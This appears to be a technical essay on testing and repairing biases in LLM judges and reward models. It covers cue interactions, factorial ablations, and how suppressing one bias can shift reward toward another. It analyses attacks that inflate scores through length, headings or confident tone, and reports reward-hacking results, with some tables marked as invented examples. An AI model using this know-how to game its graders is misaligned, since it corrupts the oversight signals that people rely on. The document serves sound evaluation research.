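To test whether a model relies too much on a contextual feature, one can keep the feature and change the rest of the text so that the right answer changes, but this also introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on sentence pairs that shared most of their words although the second didn't follow from the first. Its accuracy was 93.6% on MNLI, an ordinary inference dataset, but 56.2% on HANS, a set built to catch reliance on shared words. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain uses of the passive voice and sentences with "probably". The model may handle those constructions poorly, so the lower score doesn't measure reliance on shared words alone.

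They also compared shared words with two exclamation marks, an irrelevant feature that they had added mostly to examples with one label. After they balanced the labels, a model trained on sentences with the exclamation marks did about as well on sentences without them. A model trained on pairs with many shared words did much worse on pairs with few, even though the number of shared words no longer predicted the label. The two kinds of pair call for different knowledge. Erasing information about shared words from the model's internal representation also lowered its accuracy considerably, while erasing information about the exclamation marks didn't.

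In one artificial task, each input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the label was 1 if exactly one of two things was true: the first two numbers matched, or the sequence contained a 2. The presence of a 2 could be unrelated to the label on average, yet determine it once you knew whether the first two numbers matched. A judge could in principle behave the same way, scoring an answer 7 if it has headings or bullet points but not both, and 5 otherwise. Across the four possible versions, the average effect and Shapley value of headings are both zero, but the interaction between headings and bullet points is −4.

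In that task, a simple probe of the network could still easily detect a 2 after training on balanced data. When the label instead depended only on the matching numbers, the 2 became harder to detect as its correlation with the label fell. Finding a cue inside a repaired judge is therefore poor evidence that the repair failed, since the judge may need the cue to interpret something else.

Joshi and colleagues warn that estimating the two probabilities takes a lot of work, because someone has to check the right label after each edit. Checking a judge's own verdicts takes little work, and people only have to compare them with quality.

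### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Li and colleagues also tried to repair their car classifiers. The table shows how far accuracy fell when each cue was misleading, before and after a repair that resampled the training pictures:

| Cue the repair targeted | Drop with a misleading background, before and after | Drop with a misleading object, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 14.6 to none | 11.3 to 36.4 |
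| Object | 15.4 to 60.2 | 11.0 to none |
| Both | 15.3 to 4.7 | 11.2 to 0.3 |

Correcting for one cue made the other far more damaging. A method that targeted both avoided this, but its accuracy on the usual mixture of pictures fell from 97.6% to 71.1%, a larger drop than other methods had.

Alavi shows that removing one cue's influence can make a classifier follow another cue more often, even if it hasn't learned to rely more on that cue. In a simple linear model, the object in the picture and all the cues contribute to one total. When the background is misleading, a helpful watermark may tip the total toward the correct answer. If a repair removes the watermark's influence, the background determines the answer more often, even though its weight relative to the object hasn't changed. In an experiment with photographs of birds, a repair aimed at the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to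 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. In the worst case, where both cues were misleading, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%.

A team that repairs a judge's preference for length should therefore expect the judge's other preferences to determine more verdicts, and should test them again. Changing the prompt can also shift other preferences slightly. Soumik found that swapping the order of the two answers, a remedy for position bias, changed judges' preference for longer answers by up to 0.16 in either direction.

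The writer can also cause the shift. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This can happen even if the judge's cues don't interact, because a model in training will shift to whichever cue the judge still rewards. The evidence comes from one small model with four runs at each setting, but Fein and colleagues had expected this shift.

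Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a repair removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Among 30 published methods for reducing such biases, they found none with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend optimising answers against the repaired reward and then tracking several cues, including length and confidence, along with correctness.

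Less is known about how cues combine during training. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model trained on data with both a strong and a weak shortcut performed between models trained with each alone. Its tentative explanation is that the model relied partly on the weak shortcut and therefore less on the strong one, but it leaves the interaction to future work.

### Patterns that no single part reveals

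Another common check, called a partial-input baseline, is to hide part of the input. If a model that sees only the second sentence of an inference pair can still predict the label well, the dataset must contain some clue unrelated to inference. The corresponding check for a judge would be to predict its verdicts from length alone, or from layout alone.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a dataset that passes this check while giving away every label. They added one code word to each sentence, and the label followed from the pair of code words:

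| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| First sentence has C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| First sentence has E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so the code word in one sentence helps predict the label only when combined with the code word in the other. A model that sees both sentences can get every label right without understanding either. A test that examined the code words one at a time would miss this joint cue.

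Real data contain milder cases. In SNLI, another inference dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the examples that had looked too hard to guess from the second sentence alone. The model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it saw the word "camera", presumably because people in photographs smile at cameras. Some of the added nouns may carry legitimate information, such as "train" in a sentence about toys, so the 15% probably doesn't all come from spurious cues.

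*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists in the data, but not that a particular model uses it. The paper therefore moves one cue within the same record and checks accuracy as well as whether the answer follows the cue, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it.

### How many versions does a full test need?

The most direct way to detect interactions is a full factorial test, which scores every combination of the cues. Two cues require four versions of an answer, and eight require 2⁸ = 256. Eight cues form only 28 pairs, so most of the 256 versions serve to detect interactions among three or more cues.

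| Design for eight cues | Versions | What it can miss among the listed cues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked answer, then remove each cue | 9 | Redundant cues |
| The same, then remove each pair | 37 | A cue with two or more backups |
| A sixteenth of the full grid | 16 | Which pairs interact |
| A quarter of the full grid | 64 | Interactions of three or more cues |
| Full grid | 256 | Nothing, given enough data |

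Designs that use part of the grid are called fractional factorials. They choose the versions so that the effects of interest don't get mixed up with each other, but some effects always do. Suppose the three cues are headings, length and confidence. Instead of all eight combinations, a tester scores the three versions with a single cue and the version with all three. The judge ignores headings and adds 2 points only when length and confidence appear together. The single-cue versions each score 5 and the full version scores 7. The two versions with headings therefore average 6 and the two without average 5, so headings seem to be worth a point. This design can't separate the effect of headings from the interaction between length and confidence.

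For eight cues, 64 well-chosen versions are enough to estimate each cue's individual effect and all 28 pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more cues are negligible. A set of 16 can be enough to separate the individual effects from the pairwise interactions, but the pairwise interactions are mixed with one another in groups of four.

Interactions also take more data to detect. When the paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.0, detecting an effect of 0.2 points took 196 questions with two versions each, or 392 scores. An interaction of 0.2 points is a difference between two such differences. If their errors are independent, detecting it takes 392 questions with four versions each, or 1,568 scores.

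The full grid needs fewer answers than its size suggests, because each score helps to estimate every effect at once. If the tester spreads 1,568 answers over the 256 combinations, about six for each, and adjusts for differences between the questions, they can estimate all 28 pairwise interactions about as precisely as the single one. Testing 28 interactions at the 5% level would still produce 1.4 false alarms on average, so the threshold has to be stricter or the promising pairs need a second test on new questions. Researchers may also want more answers per combination. The check in *BiAxisBias* used about 200 responses for each of 24 combinations, for each of seven models.

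Making the edits is harder than scoring them. Each combination may require several changes to one text, and every change can damage the text or alter something else. Some combinations barely make sense, such as a two-sentence answer with six headings. Placebo edits also have to match the candidate edits. When Alavi compared candidate edits with mild changes such as flipping or cropping the picture, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. When Alavi used placebos of that kind as the comparison, the test confirmed none.

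### Removing cues in groups

A tester who can't run the whole grid can begin by removing all the listed cues at once. If the gain remains, either the list is incomplete or the answer really is better. If the gain disappears, at least one listed cue matters, assuming the placebo leaves the gain in place.

Repeatedly halving the list of suspected cues can quickly find a single responsible cue. It fails when redundant cues fall into different halves, because the gain remains whichever half the tester removes.

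A better search looks for the smallest set of cues that is enough to produce the gain. The tester starts from the attacked answer and removes one cue at a time, restoring it only if the gain disappears. With eight cues, this takes eight steps. If the gain needs both headings and confidence, the search keeps both, but if either is enough, it keeps only the one it tested last. To find the other, the tester permanently removes the cue that was kept and starts again from the attacked answer. Repeating this until the gain disappears yields several sufficient sets, though not necessarily all of them.

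The tester should compare each version's gain with the original gain. If they compare each version only with the one before it, they could dismiss eight losses of 0.1 points as negligible, even though together these remove 0.8 points. The search also assumes that adding a cue never lowers the score, which is false for the newer reward models that penalise length.

A repair can work without covering every cue. In Alavi's linear model, quality only has to outweigh the remaining cues combined. Suppose a better answer gains 3 points of margin from its quality, and four cues are worth 2, 2, 1 and 1 points. Repairing the two strongest leaves only 2 points for the others, so the better answer wins even when every remaining cue favours its rival. This assumes that the cues' effects add together, so it needs checking on answers that contain all the unrepaired cues at once.

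### Cues nobody listed

All of these designs test only the cues that the tester thinks to list. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures labelled "carton" in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, had a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures lowered the accuracy of the classifiers they tested by 10.7 points on average, and by 26.7 points for a widely used one. A full factorial test of background and texture, the cues researchers already knew about, would not have varied the watermark.

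Feng and colleagues argue that listing every way to cheat is infeasible, because anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have rules that solve the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual evaluations of a repaired model confirm that it avoids the known shortcuts, but not that it now uses meaningful features.

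Software can help extend the list. Alavi's method compares the examples a classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with the ones it gets right most confidently, and has a language model suggest what distinguishes them. Starting without a list, it identified the background and the watermark in the bird photographs. Testing the suggestions was harder. When a program also made the edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check changed the kind of background.

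An unlisted cue can also distort the results for the listed ones. Suppose a judge rewards headings only in answers with a confident tone, and the tester varies headings and length in attacked answers that all sound confident. Headings will appear to add 2 points without interacting with any other cue, but they will add nothing to a plainly worded answer. Running the same grid on both the attacked and the plain answers would reveal this difference. The tester would then know that something else in the attacked text matters, but would still have to guess that it was the tone.

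## Can the tests show that different attacks share one flaw?

The tests so far diagnose one attack at a time, but a team with a hundred successful attacks also needs to know how many flaws to repair. To find out, it can run the same ablations on every attack and compare the results. If several attacks lose their gain when the team removes the same cue, they may exploit the same flaw, even if they look different.

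### Six attacks and three cues

Suppose six attacks each make a judge overrate answers. For each attack, a team removes the extra length, the headings and the confident tone, one at a time, and makes a matching placebo edit for each removal. The table shows how much of each attack's gain is due to each cue, after allowing for the effect of the placebo edit.

| Attack | Gain (points) | Due to length | Due to headings | Due to confident tone |
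|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history essay | 2.0 | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Wrong maths solution in many short sections | 1.6 | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| Two-sentence medical answer | 1.2 | – | – | 92% |
| Chatty travel advice | 1.8 | 6% | 0% | 89% |
| Summary that repeats itself | 1.5 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Explanation of code under many headings | 1.4 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The essay, the maths solution, the medical answer and the travel advice all lose about 90% of their gain without the confident tone, so these four attacks seem to share one flaw. Someone sorting all six attacks by appearance would probably list six flaws, since a long essay and a two-sentence answer have nothing obvious in common. The team now has three suspected flaws and can start with the shared one.

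The dashes mean that the medical answer had no extra length or headings to remove, so neither cue can explain its gain. The table uses percentages because points would make attacks that differ only in strength look different. Removing the tone lowers the history essay's score by 1.8 points and the medical answer's by 1.1, but in both cases that is nearly all of the gain.

With 196 questions per attack and the same spread of scores as before, each loss has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, or 7% of the largest gain and 12% of the smallest. The difference between 89% and 94% is therefore within the margin of error, while the difference between 90% and 7% is well outside it.

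Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, came close to filling in the length column for real answers. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers to a different length with the same meaning. They classed 47% of the pairs as length-biased, meaning that a reward model reversed its choice in more than half of the new comparisons for that pair.

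The share among all verdicts is probably lower, because they selected pairs in which the longer answer won. Some of the rewrites paraphrased the answer or changed its format, and either change alone could reverse a close verdict. They tested only length, so their results can't show which of the other pairs share a different flaw.

### What a shared profile leaves open

A single edit can remove cues that exploit different flaws. For example, an edit that removes "confident tone" might both add hedging and delete claims to have checked the work. If the judge has a separate tendency to reward unhedged answers and another to reward those claims, the edit will make attacks on two flaws look alike. The team can check for this by testing one edit that only adds hedging and another that only deletes the claims.

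Coincidence is also likely with so few cues. If the six attacks exploit six different flaws, and each flaw happens to respond to just one of the three edits, with all three equally likely, then four or more attacks would respond to the same edit 30% of the time. With ten cues in the table, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

Attacks with different profiles may still share a flaw. If a confident tone and headings can each fool this judge alone, removing the tone would not stop an attack that uses both, so that attack would look unrelated to the four that depend on tone.

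The team can also add a confident tone to the plain answers for all six sets of questions. If this raises the scores for history and travel but not for medicine, the medical answer's gain probably came from something else that the earlier tone edit removed.

Even a correct grouping of attacks applies only to the judge that produced the scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, on the same benchmark. FsfairX chose the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 77.9% of the time when it was the shorter one. GRM's figures were 89.9% and 89.3%. These results don't come from ablations, so FsfairX may be responding to something that correlates with length. Still, attacks that all exploit length in FsfairX may fail on GRM, or may work on it for different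 reasons.

### Changing the judge instead of the answer

Cue ablation changes the answer and keeps the judge the same. The complementary test trains the judge to ignore one cue, then gives it the original attacks unchanged. If the four attacks all work because the judge is swayed by confidence, training it to ignore confidence should stop all four but not the other two.

Because nobody edits the attacks, this test can't damage them or remove a second cue from them by accident. But training can change much more about a judge than its response to one cue. The team therefore needs a placebo here too, such as a copy of the judge trained on the same number of edited pairs that leave the suspected cue alone. These are invented results:

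| Attack | Gain with the original judge | Gain after placebo training | Gain after training to ignore tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Maths solution | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Medical answer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Travel advice | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Repetitive summary | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Code explanation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The training stopped three of the four attacks. The medical answer kept almost all its gain, even though its profile had matched those of the other three. It may exploit a different flaw, or the training examples may have missed its particular kind of confidence. The team could remove the confident tone from the medical answer again and score the edited version with the retrained judge. If the gain disappears, the judge still rewards something that the tone edit removes.

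The choice of training examples also matters. If the team trains the judge on all four attacks and all four stop working, the judge may have learned to resist each one separately. Training on the history essays alone is more informative, because the team can then see whether the maths, medical and travel attacks stop working too.

### How researchers make the training pairs

Kim and colleagues start from pairs in which the judge preferred a long answer, A, to a shorter one, B, but switched to B when A was cut to B's length. They train the judge to prefer B to the shortened A. They also write a worse version of A at its original length, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information, and train the judge to prefer the original A. These training pairs are meant to teach the judge to ignore length while still responding to content. After removing duplicates, they had 412,286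 training pairs.

The label on the shortened pair is the weak point. It comes from a reward model, on the assumption that any preference between answers of equal length reflects their content. If that model chose B for its headings, training would teach the new judge to treat headings as a sign of quality.

A method called Crome avoids naming the cue at all. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them, and the judge learns to prefer the better version. To teach the judge to ignore everything else, they place two answers under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training penalty for such a pair is

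penalty = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function. The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Neither answer addresses the unrelated question, so the judge has no good reason to prefer one. The same trick could provide a quick test of an attack. If the attacked answer still outscores the plain one under an unrelated question, its relevance and correctness can't explain the gain. But a judge might behave differently when both answers are useless, so a gain that vanishes under this test would be harder to interpret.

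To train a reward model to resist a named cue, *RewardExplainer* inserts the cue into the worse of two answers, leaves the better answer unchanged, checks that it is still better, and trains the model to keep preferring it. This suits the causal test well because the team knows which cue the training targets.

### What happened to the retrained judges

Kim and colleagues retrained an existing reward model on their edited pairs. These are its accuracy figures before and after:

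| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena pairs where the preferred answer was much shorter | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |

The first row shows that the model chose the longer answer much less often, but every figure in the last column is close to 50%, the score a judge would get by guessing at random. An attack can stop working because the judge no longer distinguishes between answers, so the test means little unless the judge remains accurate.

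The retrained model's scores do seem to contain some information. A language model trained on them won 32.6% of its comparisons with Llama 2 7B, compared with 28.5% for one trained on the original reward model's scores. Its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%. However, the average length of its answers fell by about half during this training, from 2,061 to 1,118. A judge whose scores didn't depend on length would give a model no direct incentive to write less, so the retrained one may now reward something that goes with short answers.

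Kim and colleagues also tried a lighter form of training on the same edited pairs, adjusting only a small number of added weights. Accuracy on the pairs with a much shorter preferred answer stayed at 24.8%. So an attack may still work after a repair because the training was too weak to change the judge.

Crome did better at keeping the judge useful. With one base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8% with Crome. Srivastava and colleagues also found that Crome did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration in reWordBench, which its training had not included.

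Much of that advantage may come from Crome being a better judge to begin with. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered examples than on the originals, compared with 21.5% for an earlier method that also adds artificial training pairs. Because Crome doesn't target a particular cue, its success doesn't show which flaw an attack exploited.

### Verifiers that prefer longer reasoning

Some verifiers score each step of a mathematical solution instead of just the final answer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps by repeating them or having a language model reword them, without changing their meaning or correctness. The verifier consistently gave the longer steps higher scores.

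Their repair corrects the scores instead of training on edited pairs:

corrected score = r · g − c · g − α · length

Here r is the verifier's score, g is a second network's output (between 0 and 1), and c and α are constants. The second network receives the step with random noise added, so that it can't easily use the step's meaning. Training pushes g to correlate with length and r not to.

Zheng and colleagues then used the verifier to choose the best of 16 solutions to each of 500 problems:

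| Model that wrote the solutions | Accuracy, before and after | Average length, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8% to 49.2% | 556 to 313 |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 37.0% to 37.2% | 555 to 376 |
| MuggleMath 13B | 30.4% to 31.4% | 411 to 309 |

The formula subtracts points for length, so shorter solutions are expected. The change in accuracy is more informative. For Llama 3 70B, the verifier chose correct solutions to a net 22 more problems, so some wrong solutions may previously have won because they were long. For the other two models, the gains were only 1 and 5 problems.

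It is less clear that the repair worked by fixing the length preference. When Zheng and colleagues left out only the direct penalty for length, Llama's accuracy was still 48.2%, although the chosen solutions were only 11% shorter than with the original verifier. The direct penalty alone left accuracy at 44.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second network and the joint training, which may have changed the verifier's response to much more than length. The first two terms of the formula combine to g(r − c), so a larger g lowers the score only when r is below c. A placebo version, with a second network trained to track something unrelated, would help show how much of the improvement depends on length.

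They did repeat their original test on the repaired verifier, and the scores for the original and lengthened steps were much closer than before. This is good evidence that the verifier responds less to added words. It doesn't show that the verifier handles naturally short steps correctly, and Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

### One repair can fix several apparent flaws

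A much simpler repair gives a better idea of how apparent flaws can overlap. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty that subtracts 0.001 points per character from a reward model's score and changes nothing else. These are the results for FsfairX:

| Pairs where the better answer has | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer characters | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| Fewer paragraphs | 75.6% | 86.6% |
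| Fewer exclamation marks | 71.1% | 77.3% |

The penalty for length also corrected many of FsfairX's errors that looked like a preference for paragraphs or exclamation marks, and it helped most with the paragraphs. The middle column alone therefore doesn't show that FsfairX has three separate flaws.

That doesn't prove FsfairX rewards length and ignores paragraphs. Longer answers usually have more paragraphs, so a penalty for length also lowers the scores of answers with many paragraphs, whichever cue the judge rewards. Knowing that one repair reduces all three kinds of error is useful, but the team would still need ablations to learn which cue caused the errors.

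The main method in the same paper finds the judge's neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five cues, and fixes those neurons at their median values whenever the judge scores an answer. In FsfairX, this changed the three accuracies above by about 1 point or less, and the accuracy for paragraphs fell. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the repairs for different cues interfere with each other, but leave the question to future work.

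### Did the repairs reach the flaw?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that judges of mid-2025 accepted replies with no content, and that retrained judges resisted them. Such a result can mean that the judge lost the underlying flaw, or that it learned to recognise one kind of bad reply. Testing the judge on new replies of the same kind rules out memorisation but doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, the team needs to test it on attacks that look different but had the same profile before the repair, and on new attacks found by searching against the repaired judge.

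The test also needs examples where the cue goes with the better answer. Shinoda and colleagues applied the length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. When the worse answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%. When the better answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. A team that tested only attacks would have seen a large improvement, even though the correction mostly exchanged one kind of error for another.

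Evidence that a judge has become less biased can be misleading. NCSOFT's reward model was meant to correct biases in FsfairX. Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found that its length bias had fallen less than a simple comparison suggested, and that it might have begun to penalise complexity.

The two findings may be connected. If a repair made the judge respond less to complexity, and long answers tend to be more complex, the simple comparison would show a weaker preference for length even if the judge still responded to length itself as strongly as before.

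But RATE may understate the improvement if its rewrites differ less in length than the original answers do, so the percentage reduction in the effect of length would be a fairer measure. The check also compares two finished models without a placebo-trained one, so the possible penalty for complexity may come from some other difference in how NCSOFT trained its model.

### Counting flaws in adversarial search

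Researchers who automate the search for attacks already worry about finding the same one repeatedly. Most of their work is on attacks that make a language model misbehave, rather than attacks on judges, but they also have to decide which attacks count as different.

Some methods compare the attacks' wording, or numerical representations of their meaning. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks can vary in those representations without varying in style or kind of harm, and it rewards variety in style and harm directly. According to *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), other methods also sort attacks by style, risk category or similar descriptions, while its own method groups attacks by their text. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods that reward an attack for being new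 or different from earlier attempts.

Other papers come closer to counting weaknesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique confirmed vulnerabilities and how many of six threat categories they cover. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests AI agents, sorts confirmed vulnerabilities by consequence, attack method and where the attack entered the system. It then calculates the probability that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories.

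That measure depends heavily on how the team categorizes the attacks. If the team counts the six invented attacks as six types because they look different, the probability is 1 − 6 × (1/6)² = 0.83. If it groups them by the cue they depend on, the groups have four, one and one members, and the probability is 1 − (4² + 1² + 1²)/6² = 0.50. A search could therefore score well for diversity even if most of the attacks it finds exploit the same flaw.

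None of these measures involves removing a cue to see which attacks stop working, and there seems to be no published adversarial search that counts a judge's flaws this way. The closest is probably *RewardExplainer*, which starts from pairs of answers instead of attacks. A language model proposes behaviours that a reward model might be rewarding, and each behaviour is then added to the lower-scoring answer and removed from the higher-scoring one. Before training on the results of these tests, 25% to 40% of the proposals changed the score in the expected direction in both tests. Afterwards 38% to 48% did, so more than half still failed at least one test.
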